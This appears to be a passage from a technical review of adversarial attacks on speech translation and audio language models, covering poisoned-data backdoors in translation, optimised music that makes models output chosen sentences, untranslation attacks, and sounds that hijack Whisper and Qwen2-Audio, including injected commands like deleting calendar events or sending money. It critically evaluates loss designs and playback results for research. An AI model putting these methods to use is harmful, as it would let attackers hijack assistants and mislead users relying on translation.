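Text translation models are vulnerable to a related attack that takes place before training. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger word, so that when the trigger appears in the input, the translation contains a word the attacker wants. This requires getting false sentence pairs into the training data, but not access to the model's weights.

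Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained models on English and five Asian languages. They poisoned only the data for translating Malay into Javanese and then tested translation from Indonesian into English. They report an average success rate of 20% with less than 0.01% of the data poisoned.

The 20% figure overstates how far the backdoor spread between languages, because the method behind it hides Indonesian–English sentence pairs in the Malay–Javanese data. The model therefore sees poisoned examples in the tested languages. A filter that checks the language of each sentence also removed about half of these pairs. The two methods that changed only Malay and Javanese sentences reached 13 to 14% on Indonesian to English, which is still notable because the data for that language pair was clean.

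Malay and Indonesian share many words, and the model uses one vocabulary and one set of parameters for all its languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that enough poisoned examples teach the model to respond to the trigger word regardless of the language tag or context. A second experiment supports this. They poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with trigger words in Tamil script, which none of the other languages uses. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time from Tamil into Javanese and about 62% from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never worked from English into Indonesian, and words with the same meaning in Latin letters did not trigger it.

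So this backdoor spread through a word's written form, not its meaning. The attack on Seamless can't work through written form alone, because the decoder has to output different words in each language and adding Mandarin to the attack improved the results in Italian and Spanish.

Backdoors in large language models may depend more on meaning. *TuBA* (2024) extended this research from translation systems to models trained to follow instructions. According to a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), such backdoors carried over between languages even when the trigger was a topic instead of a fixed word, and more capable models were more susceptible. This is closer to the mechanism Liu and colleagues propose for speech, although their attack must find the shared meaning in a model trained without tampering.

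## Generated music and playback through loudspeakers

Words in the carrier interfere with a perturbation. Music has no words, but Liu and colleagues noticed that speech translation models still turn pure music into specific sentences. They don't report which sentences or how often this happens, but it follows from token-by-token decoding. The decoder outputs nothing only if the end token scores highest at the first step, and a model trained mostly on recordings of speech has probably seen few examples where the correct output is empty.

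An attacker can therefore search for music that the model translates as a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner did something similar for speech recognition by altering clips of classical music, whereas Liu and colleagues generate the whole piece.

### How the generator makes music

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. During training, its developers take a real piece of music and add a little random noise to it over and over, until almost nothing else is left. Each step follows

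$$\omega_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;\omega_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\eta_t$$

where ω is the music in a compressed form, $\eta_t$ is new random noise and $\beta_t$ controls how much of it goes in. If $\beta_t$ were always 0.02, each step would shrink the music to 99% of its previous strength. After 200 steps it would be down to about 13%, and noise would make up roughly 98% of the energy.

A neural network learns to reverse these steps. To generate a new piece, it starts from pure noise, $\omega_T$, and removes some of it at each step until only compressed music, $\omega_0$, remains. A decoder then converts $\omega_0$ into sound. Different starting noise leads to a different piece.

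Liu and colleagues use MuNet, a network from the text-to-music system Mustango. It also takes a written description of the music, a chord sequence and a beat. Three encoders convert these inputs into lists of numbers that guide every step.

### What the attack changes

In each iteration of the attack, the generator produces a piece of music and the translator translates it into every attack language. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss back through the translator and all the noise-removal steps, and uses it to adjust the starting noise and the weights of the chord and beat encoders. The stopping rule is the same as for perturbations.

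MuNet and the written description stay the same, which helps keep the result musical because MuNet has learned to turn noise into music. But it learned this only from ordinary random noise, and the adjusted noise could drift away from that. The published procedure adds a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Liu and colleagues don't explain the penalty, but it presumably keeps the adjusted noise similar to the starting noise.

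An attacker who changes the chord encoder's weights can make it convert an input such as C major into numbers that no real chord would produce. This gives finer control than picking chords from a list, but the music may no longer follow the chords in the input. Liu and colleagues report no attack that adjusts only the noise, so it's unclear how much the encoders contribute.

They also changed the loss. Translation models rarely see music in training, and Liu and colleagues say that the model tends to produce the target sentence with low confidence during the search. In their view, this makes the search unstable and the results less likely to carry over to other languages. They therefore added a term that rewards high scores for the target tokens. For a single target token *t*, the new loss is

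$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(t) - \alpha\, s_t, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

where $s_t$ is the score the decoder gives the token before it converts all scores *v* in the vocabulary into probabilities, and α sets the weight of the new term.

Suppose the target token has a score of 5, its only serious competitor has a score of 4, and α is 0.1. The target's probability is then 0.73, and raising its score by a small amount lowers the cross-entropy part of the loss by 0.27 times that amount. Once the score reaches 8, the probability is 0.98 and the factor is only 0.02, so raising the score further barely reduces cross-entropy. The new term still has a factor of 0.1, so the search keeps increasing the target's lead.

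However, the term lets the search lower the loss by raising all the scores together, which doesn't make the target more probable. If both scores rise by 2, for example, the loss falls by 0.2 but the probabilities don't change. Rewarding the gap between the target's score and its best competitor's would avoid this. Liu and colleagues don't compare attacks with and without the term, so there is no direct evidence that it helped.

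### Sending the music straight to the model

For the digital tests, Liu and colleagues added five target sentences to the original five, including "This is ridiculous" and "Stop bothering me", for a total of ten cases per setting. The table shows successes out of ten on Seamless Large. In the last row, each result comes from a separate attack that used only that column's output language.

| Attack languages | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
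|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| English, Mandarin | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Only the output language | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The attacks in the last row succeeded in 50 of 60 cases, or 83%, compared with 85% for perturbations with a budget of 0.1 in the equivalent test. Generated music therefore works about as well as altering a recording, even though the attacker can't set individual audio samples directly.

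Oddly, music optimised for the other four languages succeeded in Italian in nine of ten cases, while music optimised for Italian alone succeeded in six of ten. With so few cases, this could be chance. But the perturbation attack on Canary also worked better in English with a second attack language, so additional languages may make the search easier.

With English as the only attack language, generated music succeeded in 30 of 50 cases in unseen languages, compared with 112 of 300 for perturbations with a budget of 0.1. The music also produced outputs closer to the target, with an average ESIM of about 0.50 compared with 0.34, so the success thresholds don't explain the whole difference in success rates.

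Raising the perturbation budget to 0.5, which can drown out most of the speech, barely improved transfer from English, so the absence of competing speech is probably not the main reason music transfers better. The new loss term or the generator's limits on the sound could be responsible. The targets also differ, since the perturbation tests used only the original five. One of the new targets, "This is unbelievable", is a stock phrase that may be easier to produce in any language. Using the new loss term in the perturbation attack, and comparing results only on the five shared targets, would help separate these explanations.

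With four attack languages, the success rates are close to the maximum, but some outputs still don't closely match the target wording. All ten Spanish outputs counted as successes, yet their average ESIM was 0.80, which means that at least two of them differed from the target sentence.

The results on other models are similar. When English was both the attack and output language, the music succeeded in 29 of 30 cases on the three other Seamless models. On Canary, music optimised only for English succeeded in 7 of 10 cases in English and in 6 to 9 of 10 in each of the other three languages. When Liu and colleagues optimised for all four languages, all 40 outputs counted as successes.

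The style of music made little difference to the attack's success. Liu and colleagues used techno by default and also tried classical and orchestral music, with English as the attack language. Across these styles, the attack succeeded eight to ten times in English and 29 to 33 times out of 50 in the five unseen languages. An attacker could therefore probably choose a style that suits the video or event. Listeners gave the music high ratings on average, but the ratings did not measure how natural it would seem in a meeting.

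### Preparing a sound for a room

Playing the music through a loudspeaker changes it before it reaches the model. The loudspeaker and microphone handle some frequencies better than others, the walls add echoes, and the microphone picks up other sounds. Any of these changes could make an attack fail if it depends on fine details of the audio.

Liu and colleagues therefore simulated a room while optimising the music. In simplified form, their loss becomes an average over random conditions:

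$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{r,s,n}\big[\mathcal{L}(r * w + s + n)\big]$$

Here *w* is the music, *s* is a clip of someone reading an audiobook, *n* is faint random noise and *r* is an impulse response, which records how a room responds to a single sharp click. Convolving the music with *r* (written ∗) adds the echoes that the room would produce. For example, if the response contains the click and one echo 20 milliseconds later at 40% strength, convolution adds a copy of the music that starts 20 milliseconds late and is 40% as strong.

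In each iteration, Liu and colleagues choose a new speech clip and, with some probability, a new impulse response. Music that works in only one simulated room produces a high loss in the others, so the search tends to find music that works in many. They don't report playing music prepared without the simulation, so we can't tell from their results how much the simulation helped.

The best evidence on this point comes from Qwen2-Audio, which is not a speech translation model but a language model that accepts sound and replies in text. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) optimised short bursts of noise to make it output either "Hey Qwen" or a request to delete the user's calendar events or send money. When they fed the noise directly into the model, the attack worked every time, with two or four seconds of noise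 and a noise budget of 0.01 or 0.1.

Sadasivan and colleagues then played four-second noises on a Chromebook laptop and recorded them with an iPhone 15. Noise prepared without any simulated distortion never produced the target. Adding random time shifts to the optimisation didn't help, either alone or combined with background noise. The target appeared 70% of the time when they combined time shifts with SpecAugment, a method that removes random bands of frequencies, and 100% of the time when they used all three distortions.

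This suggests that the earlier noises relied on narrow frequency bands that the laptop or the phone didn't reproduce properly. Liu and colleagues' simulation has no separate step that removes frequencies, although an impulse response also strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Adding one might improve their results.

The percentages are less impressive than they look, however, because Sadasivan and colleagues apparently tested each setting on a single recording. Qwen2-Audio chooses its words partly at random, and they ran it with ten random seeds per setting. A score of 100% therefore means that the model produced the target in all ten runs on one recording, not that ten playbacks worked. The jump from 0% to 70% is large, but an unusually good or bad noise in one setting could account for part of it.

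Optimising an attack for playback in a room isn't always essential. Wu and colleagues skipped this step for their universal signal, which makes the model leave speech untranslated, and it succeeded up to 40% of the time when played aloud. Training the signal on many different recordings may have made it less sensitive to small changes. Their goal was also easier, since the model already gives words in the source language a fairly high score.

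### Six pieces, played many times

Liu and colleagues tested playback with a consumer loudspeaker, a Sennheiser SP10, in a room of about 4.4 by 2.4 metres. They placed the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the recording device, either an ATR2100 microphone or an iPhone 12. The table gives the number of successes out of 60.

| Output language | Seamless Large, microphone | Seamless Large, phone | Canary, microphone | Canary, phone |
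|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 | 28 | 27 | 29 |
| Mandarin | 34 | 35 | – | – |
| German | 38 | 38 | 30 | 34 |
| French | 33 | 34 | 47 | 38 |
| Italian | 29 | 33 | – | – |
| Spanish | 27 | 25 | 36 | 41 |

Of the 1,200 outputs, 667 (56%) counted as successes. The recording device made almost no difference overall, with 332 successes for the microphone and 335 for the phone. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on one particular microphone.

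The total of 1,200 makes the result look more precise than it is, because each count out of 60 comes from only six pieces, played about ten times each. If 30 of 60 playbacks succeed, three pieces might work every time and three never, or all six might work about half the time. In the first case, an attacker could test the pieces in a similar room and keep only the reliable ones. In the second, they would have to rely on repeated playback. Reporting the successes for each piece would show which case the results are closer to.

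The uncertainty about a new piece also depends on whether the pieces behave alike. If three of the six pieces always worked and the other three never did, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pieces that work would run from about 19% to 81%, and playing the same six another hundred times wouldn't narrow it. If the pieces all behaved alike, repeated playbacks would reduce the uncertainty much more.

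It is also unclear which languages Liu and colleagues optimised these pieces for. They describe the test as "english-targeted", which could mean that English was the only attack language. But in the room, English did no better than the other languages on Seamless Large and had the fewest successes on Canary. In the digital tests on Seamless Large, music optimised only for English worked much more often in English than in unseen languages. The even results in the room would be easier to explain if the music had several attack languages. If it was optimised only for English, the transfer to other languages is impressive, but the weak English results need an explanation.

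For playback, Liu and colleagues publish only success counts, without the ESIM and NSCORE averages they give for the digital tests. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 667 outputs repeated the target and how many only just passed. This matters more for playback because distortion in the room is likely to produce partial matches. They also don't report what the models output for ordinary music of the same style. Playing a few ordinary techno recordings and scoring the outputs in the same way would show how many successes occur without an attack.

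### Speech, distance and volume

The three sets of playback tests differ in almost every condition that could affect the result:

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Sadasivan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | generated music | one-second signal | four seconds of noise |
| Intended output | chosen sentence | words in the source language | chosen sentence |
| Distance | 0.5 m | 1 m | not reported |
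| Volume | not reported | 50, 60 or 70 dB | not reported |
| People speaking | none reported | yes, before the signal | none reported |
| Success rate | 42–78% by language and device | 0%, 10% and 40% by volume | 0–100% by simulated distortions |

Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who disrupts a live conference, but their account of the playback test doesn't mention anyone speaking. They overlaid speech in the simulation during optimisation, whereas the microphone in the room apparently recorded only the music and any background noise.

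That is a reasonable test of music played during a break or before a talk, but a much weaker test of music played under a speaker's voice, when the translator would receive both at once. The model might translate only the speaker, produce the attacker's sentence, or mix the two. Optimising the music with overlaid speech should make the attacker's sentence more likely, but Liu and colleagues don't report how loud that speech was compared with the music. A live translator might also use a detector that discards sound without speech, in which case music played during a break would never reach the model.

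Wu and colleagues ran a test that was closer to a real conversation. Volunteers said English sentences of their own choice in a 4.5 by 8 metre meeting room, and a smartphone played the signal after they had finished. The model received the speech and the signal in one recording. The test shows that an attack can work after real, unscripted speech, but whether it can work while someone is speaking remains an open question.

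Volume had a large effect in that test. The attack never worked at 50 decibels, which was 7 decibels above the background noise. It worked 10% of the time at 60 decibels, about as loud as the volunteers, and 40% of the time at 70, where its sound pressure was about three times that of the speech. Wu and colleagues don't state the number of trials. If they ran ten at each volume, the difference between 0% and 10% is a single success.

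This makes it a serious gap that Liu and colleagues did not report the volume of their music, which may have been as quiet as café background music or much louder than a person talking. Distance matters for the same reason. Moving the loudspeaker from half a metre to two metres from the microphone would weaken the direct sound by about 12 decibels, while the echoes would stay roughly as loud. The 56% success rate at half a metre therefore can't be applied to a loudspeaker across a conference room.

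Sadasivan and colleagues tested sound that overlapped with speech, but their attack was untargeted. They played adversarial noise together with 25 recorded sentences and asked Qwen2-Audio for a transcript. It transcribed one sentence, about a cabin that served as a hermitage until the winter snows, as "His cabin was to perimeters until the winter snows came." The average perplexity of the output was about 14 with the adversarial noise and 3 with random noise of similar strength. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about its own words, and a value of 14 corresponds to choosing between 14 equally likely tokens at each step.

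The results varied widely, and perplexity doesn't directly count errors, so this is only moderate evidence of damage. Still, it suggests that sound from a loudspeaker can interfere with speech that occurs at the same time. Making the model output a chosen sentence while someone is speaking is harder, because the attack has to suppress the speaker's words as well as produce the chosen sentence.

A simple test of this would combine the two translation studies. Volunteers could speak in Wu and colleagues' meeting room while a loudspeaker plays Liu and colleagues' music at several volumes and distances. The experimenters would also play ordinary music at the same volumes, and use many different pieces instead of repeating six. They could then measure how often the attacker's sentence appears in the translation and how much of the speaker's meaning remains.

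An attack that works after being played and recorded in a room may also fail if the recording is altered further. Sadasivan and colleagues changed the sample rate of their "Hey Qwen" noise by 20% in either direction. After this change, the original file still worked every time, but the version recorded through the iPhone never did. Music played in a room could fail in the same way if the translation app converts the recording before passing it to the model, but neither translation study tested this on its room recordings.

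## Attacks that change the output language or the task

An attacker can also keep the speaker's meaning and change only the output language. In the untranslation attack by Wu and colleagues, an English speaker says "Hello world!" and the user has asked for French, but the model writes "Hello world!". The attack exploits the fairly high scores that Seamless gives to words in the speaker's language even when the user wants a translation.

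### How close the untranslated word comes

To measure this, they ran the same English speech through the model with two different language tokens. With the language token set to English, the model transcribes the speech, and its top-scoring output token might be "Hello". With it set to French, the model translates, and the top-scoring token might be "Bonjour". They then compared the logits (the decoder's scores before it converts them into probabilities) of both output tokens in the French run. On SeamlessM4T v2, the logits averaged 15.05 for the French output token, 7.35 for the English one and 1.09 across the whole vocabulary. The pattern was similar for English to German, French to English and German to English, and on Seamless Expressive.

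Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a token whose logit is 7.7 lower is about 2,200 times less likely. This is why users don't normally see stray English words. But the English token is also about 520 times more likely than a token with an average logit, so an attacker doesn't have to raise its logit as much.

It's hard to say how big that head start is, because most of the vocabulary is unrelated to any given recording. The first word of "Are you insane?" would be a better comparison, but Wu and colleagues don't report scores for a sentence like that. Names may also inflate the average, since a sentence that opens with "Tom" can have the same first token in both languages.

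Wu and colleagues suspect three causes: the models learn transcription and translation together, some training translations keep words from the source language, and only a token in the prompt sets the output language. They don't test these explanations.

### Matching the transcript and weakening the language token

The attack uses the model's own transcription as its target. Let $Q_t$ be the probabilities for token *t* when the model transcribes the clean recording, and $P_t$ the probabilities when it translates the altered one. The soft label loss is

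$$L_s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where *i* runs through the vocabulary and *T* is the number of tokens the attacker optimises, five by default. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the user wants German and only three tokens are possible. The probabilities are invented.

| | "It" | "This" | "Es" | Soft label loss | Cross-entropy for "It" |
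|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing (the target) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Translating, clean audio | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 4.33 | 3.91 |
| Translating, altered audio | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Nearly all of the 4.33 comes from "Es", which is very likely in translation and very unlikely in transcription. The search therefore mainly lowers the probability of the German word, and there is nothing left to minimize once the probabilities match. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the probability of "It" towards 1, although the model gives it a lower probability even when transcribing.

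The second loss targets attention, the mechanism by which the decoder weighs the tokens already in place when it computes the next one. Each attention head gives these tokens weights that add up to 1, and the language token gets a share. With $w_{h,t}$ for the share it gets from head *h* at step *t*, the distraction loss is

$$L_d = -\sum_{t}\sum_{h} \log(1 - w_{h,t})$$

A weight of 0.15 adds 0.16 to the loss, and a weight of 0.6 adds 0.92. Lowering the loss makes the decoder rely less on the token that sets the output language to German.

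Wu and colleagues compute this loss in the decoder's second block. In the first block, the decoder computes attention over the existing tokens before it takes in any audio features, so the perturbation can't change those attention weights directly. But by the second block, the first may have copied information about the requested language into the other tokens' representations, and later blocks can also attend to the language token. Low attention to that token in one block therefore doesn't prove that the model has, in their word, "forgotten" the language.

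### Why the first few words are usually enough

Optimising only the first token gave an average success rate of 88.5%. Longer targets raised it at first, but beyond a certain length it levelled off or fell, probably because the search had to satisfy too many conditions at once.

In one example, the attack targeted only "With great power", and the model continued in English with "comes great responsibility". Training data rarely contains sentences that switch language partway through, so an English opening makes an English continuation much more likely. The audio also still contains the speaker's original words, so after the first few tokens, both the audio and the text so far raise the probability of the same English sentence, and only the language token raises the probability of French.

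Forcing a model to output a chosen sentence, such as "Are you insane?", is harder than changing its output language or task, because the rest of the recording is still about something else. Even the start is harder to control. When Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, they found the first token of a chosen sentence particularly difficult to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss.

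Wu and colleagues say the untranslation attack fails more often with proper nouns, though they don't count these failures. In one example, the model turned "Tom and Jerry is an animated comedy series" into "Tom and Jerry est une série comique d'animation". The attack changed the opening, which would normally be "Tom et Jerry". But foreign names and titles often appear untranslated in French text, so the model can still continue in French after an English name.

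### Results on individual recordings

In the main test, Wu and colleagues used 200 English recordings from each of six collections and asked for German output. The table gives the success rates.

| Recordings | SeamlessM4T v2 | Seamless Expressive |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 86% | 95.5% |
| TIMIT (sentences read in controlled conditions) | 89% | 89% |
| Europarl-ST (parliamentary debates) | 100% | 99.5% |
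| MuST-C (TED talks) | 90.5% | 97% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 98.5% | 96% |
| LibriSpeech, other | 96% | 97.5% |
| Average | 93.3% | 95.75% |

An attack counted as a success if an automatic classifier identified the output as English, and partly translated sentences counted as failures. This criterion is simpler and clearer than the pass marks for chosen sentences, but it doesn't check whether the English matches what the speaker said, so garbled English could also pass. On the TED talks, BLEU fell from 24.2 to 5.1 on M4T v2 and from 39.2 to 5.4 on Expressive. These drops confirm that the German translation was mostly gone, but garbled English would also lower BLEU. The word error rate against a transcript of the speech would show whether the untranslated words were correct.

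The next test varied the language pair on M4T v2, using 200 Common Voice recordings for each pair.

| Speech | English requested | French requested | German requested | Spanish requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| French | 82% | – | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| German | 78% | 79% | – | 82.5% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 73.5% | 75% | – |

The twelve rates average 80.8%, although Wu and colleagues report 80.19%. The language of the speech affects the rate more than the requested language does. When the other is held fixed, the first changes the rate by up to 11.5 points and the second by at most 4.5. The 93.3% average for English speech is too optimistic as a general figure, partly because English was one of the easier languages and partly because Common Voice was the hardest dataset for this model.

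The attack reached a success rate of 87.5% at a budget of 0.001, a tenth of the default. However, the perturbation starts from a clip of background music with an amplitude of 0.1, and the published procedure limits only how far each sample can move away from that music. At a budget of 0.001, the optimised change is at most a hundredth of the music's peak, but the altered recording contains the music too, so the result doesn't show that a sound with a total amplitude of 0.001 can stop a translation. The music alone doesn't explain the results either, because success increased with the budget up to about 0.01.

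### One signal for many speakers

Wu and colleagues first tried to overlay a universal perturbation on any speech, but every attempt failed. Appending a one-second signal after the speech worked much better. They trained the signal on nine-tenths of each collection and tested it on the remaining tenth or on other collections. In the table, Common Voice 16.1 and 17.0 are different releases, and "all four" means the training data combined every collection.

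| Tested on | Trained on Common Voice 16.1 | Trained on Common Voice 17.0 | Trained on TIMIT | Trained on MuST-C | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 16.1 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 15% | 6.4% | 75.8% |
| Common Voice 17.0 | 70.4% | 77.4% | 15% | 4.6% | 73.4% |
| TIMIT | 77% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 12.8% | 89.6% |
| MuST-C | 73.4% | 73.6% | 69.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

The signal trained on all four averaged 79.15%. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to recording quality, arguing that a signal trained on the varied and often noisy recordings in Common Voice also works on clean speech, but not the other way round. This fits the two Common Voice columns well, but it doesn't explain why a signal trained on TIMIT worked on 69% of the TED talks when one trained on TED talks worked on only 13% of TIMIT. Both collections are relatively clean, so something else must matter too,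 perhaps clip length or speaking style.

The signal also has to last long enough to work. It succeeded 17% of the time at half a second, 63% at three-quarters of a second, and 76% at one second. Extending it to a second and a half added only three percentage points. Sentence length made little difference beyond three words.

This version is loud. Its budget is 0.3, thirty times the default for individual recordings, and it starts from noise with an amplitude of 0.1.

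### Fooling Whisper about the language or the task

Whisper can detect the spoken language if the user doesn't set it. This gives the attacker a much simpler target than a sentence, because the detector outputs only one label per recording. Olivier and Raj altered speech in seven languages to make Whisper detect English, Tagalog or Serbian. The perturbation was 45 decibels below the speech, or about 1/180 of its amplitude, and the search took 30 steps.

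The attack did the most damage in languages with little training data. Word error rates exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and were at least 75% for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For Italian and English, they rose by 16 to 60 percentage points, except when the attack tried to make Whisper detect English in English speech, which had no effect. In the languages with little data, the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true language and the attacker's target language.

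A universal version also worked, though less well. Olivier and Raj trained one 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences, and it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40% in every language at about 40 decibels below the speech. Attempts to add a universal signal over speech failed on Seamless, which may be due to the attack's goal as much as to the model. The attack on Whisper only had to make its language detector choose Serbian every time, while the attack on Seamless had to override a language the user had requested.

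Some independent evidence suggests that changing the detected language requires only a small change inside the model. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) studied systems that transcribe speech as phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. They averaged each system's internal features for each of 16 languages. The differences between these averages took up only 15 directions, less than 2% of the features' dimensions. They then replaced the part of a recording's features in those directions with another language's average. This made two phoneme recognisers miss 86 to 88% of the phonemes they had previously recognised that are unique to the original language. Replacing an equally large random part of the features had almost no effect.

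Yanuka and colleagues found similar directions in Whisper, and editing them changed the language of its transcripts. They edited the features directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much the audio would have to change. The experiment also concerns the language the model detects in the speech, which matters less for Seamless because the user chooses the output language. But the finding makes it less surprising that such a faint perturbation worked on Whisper.

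Whisper's prompt also contains a task token, which sets whether the model transcribes speech or translates it into English. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, trained a short sound that makes the model translate even when the token is set to transcribe. The attacker plays it before the speech and doesn't need to know what the person will say. The table shows the results for French speech on Whisper's medium model. The second column is the average probability that a language detector assigned to English.

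| Sound before the speech | English output | BLEU against the English translation |
|---|---|---|
| None, set to transcribe | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.64 seconds, amplitude up to 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| 0.64 seconds, amplitude up to 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| 5.12 seconds, amplitude up to 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| None, set to translate | 100% | 17.4 |

Measured by BLEU, the strongest version worked as well as switching the task token. It is hard to see how its limit of 2.0 could keep the sound somewhat imperceptible, which is the purpose Raina and Gales give for their limits. If they used the usual scale, on which 1 is the loudest value a file can hold, a limit of 2.0 would not restrict the sound. The sound was also eight times as long as the others, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from its length and how much from its loudness.

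The output for each recording was almost always entirely French or entirely English. A stronger sound switched the output language for more recordings, but it didn't produce more sentences that mixed the two. One would expect this if the first few tokens usually determine the language of the rest.

The same method produced English for 95 to 98% of German, Russian and Korean speech, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For German, BLEU was 13.0 instead of 18.9. With Russian speech, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. The sound apparently triggered that phrase as well as the change of task. A classifier that checks only the language would miss this, which is a good reason to check the wording in untranslation attacks too.

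### Silencing one spoken language

Speech language models take their task from a written instruction, such as "Translate the speech into French." In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to override that instruction in Qwen2-Audio by playing a 3.2-second sound before English speech. A language detector gave the output an average probability of 81% of being French without the attack and 96% of being English with it.

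This attack is the closest parallel to untranslation, and here the researchers did check the words in the output. The English output had a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when they asked the model for a transcript. They trained the sound only with the instruction that asked for French, but it also worked when the instruction asked for Chinese. Using the model's own transcripts as the target worked slightly better than using human transcripts, which gave a word error rate of 7.2%. This supports the choice of target in the untranslation attack.

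To separate changes in language from changes in task, Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to identify the speaker's gender and answer in French. With the sound trained on the model's own transcripts, the model still identified the gender correctly 91.5% of the time, but answered mostly in English. With the sound trained on human transcripts, it often transcribed the speech instead, and accuracy fell to 55.6%. So two sounds can have nearly the same effect on translation even though one mainly changes the language and the other also changes the task.

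They also trained sounds that affect the model only when the speech is in a chosen language. In this experiment, Qwen2-Audio's task was transcription, and the attacker wanted it to output nothing for the chosen language and a normal transcript for the other.

| Language to silence | Silenced as intended | Language to keep | Silenced by mistake | Word error rate of the kept language, before and after |
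|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.4% | French | 0% | 10.3%, 12.6% |
| French | 62.1% | English | 2.6% | 5.6%, 19.0% |
| English | 85.4% | Mandarin | 0% | 9.9%, 10.3% |
| Mandarin | 92.6% | English | 0% | 5.6%, 14.9% |

(For Mandarin, the error rate counts characters.) In a multilingual meeting, such a sound could silence some participants while the system kept working for others, so the organisers might blame an accent or a bad microphone. The sound is less selective than Ma and colleagues suggest. When English was the language they meant to preserve, its error rate roughly tripled, although they describe the preserved language as not significantly affected.

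They attribute the better results with Mandarin to its greater distance from English. This explanation fits the difference between silencing Mandarin and silencing French, but English was equally easy to silence in both pairs. The experiment covers only transcription, so it doesn't show whether a sound could stop Seamless from translating one language but not another.

### Does changing the language take a smaller signal?

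The table puts the closest comparisons side by side.

| Study | Model | Change | Size of the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SeamlessM4T v2 | chosen sentence | up to 0.01 | 42% success |
| Wu and colleagues | SeamlessM4T v2 | no translation | within 0.01 of added music | 86–100% success |
| Olivier and Raj | Whisper medium | chosen sentence | about 30 dB below the speech | 65% success |
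| Olivier and Raj | Whisper medium | wrong language detected | 45 dB below the speech | word error rate up by 16 points or more in most cases |
| Raina and Gales | Whisper medium | translation instead of transcript | 0.64 seconds, up to 0.02 | about 43% English output |

On Seamless, untranslation succeeded about twice as often as targeting a chosen sentence at the same nominal budget. But the two budgets are very different because the untranslation attack also adds music. The music's peak amplitude of 0.1 equals the larger budget at which Liu and colleagues reached their chosen sentence in 54 of 60 cases on the same model. The recordings and success criteria also differ. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that the optimised part of the signal can be smaller for untranslation, not that the total added sound can be quieter.

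Whisper provides a better comparison because the same researchers attacked both its language detection and its output text on the same model. The text attack had to produce exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com". It took a perturbation with about six times the amplitude of the one that fooled the language detector, and a search of up to 2,000 steps instead of 30. However, they tried the sentence on only 17 recordings, and they measured the language attack by its damage to the transcript, which is much easier to achieve than an exact match. Even an untargeted attack at 40 decibels below the speech raised the medium model's word error rate from 1.5% to 38.9% on English audiobooks.

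It still seems likely that an attacker needs a smaller signal to change the language than to choose the sentence. The untranslated words are already in the audio, the decoder already gives them more probability than an arbitrary sentence, and changing one token is often enough. Even so, not every such attack is quiet, as the universal signals for Seamless and Whisper show. Wu and colleagues could measure the difference on Seamless by running both attacks on the same recordings, without the music, and noting the smallest perturbation budget at which each one succeeds.

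## Can listeners hear the attack?

At the default perturbation budget of 0.1, people can probably still understand the speech but would almost certainly hear noise. Liu and colleagues call their perturbations "imperceptible" and "undetectable to human listeners", but their own measurements don't support this at that budget.

### From a budget to a loudness

The formula 20 log₁₀ ε converts a budget ε to decibels relative to full scale. A budget of 0.5 is −6 decibels, 0.1 is −20, 0.01 is −40 and 0.001 is −60.

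How audible a perturbation is depends on how loud it is compared with the speech. Speech has sharp peaks and many quiet moments, so its average level is far below its peak. For example, a clip might have an average (root mean square) amplitude of 0.05. A perturbation whose samples are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 has an average amplitude of about 0.058. Keeping only the band from 1 to 4 kHz, as Liu and colleagues do, would reduce this to about 0.035 if the energy was the same at all frequencies. The speech would then be only 3 decibels stronger than the noise. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would be 23 decibels stronger. During pauses, there is no speech to cover the noise.

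The filter may help less than Liu and colleagues expect. It removes energy, but it keeps the frequencies to which human hearing is most sensitive, roughly 2 to 4 kHz. Most of the energy in speech is at lower frequencies, so speech masks noise in this range less well.

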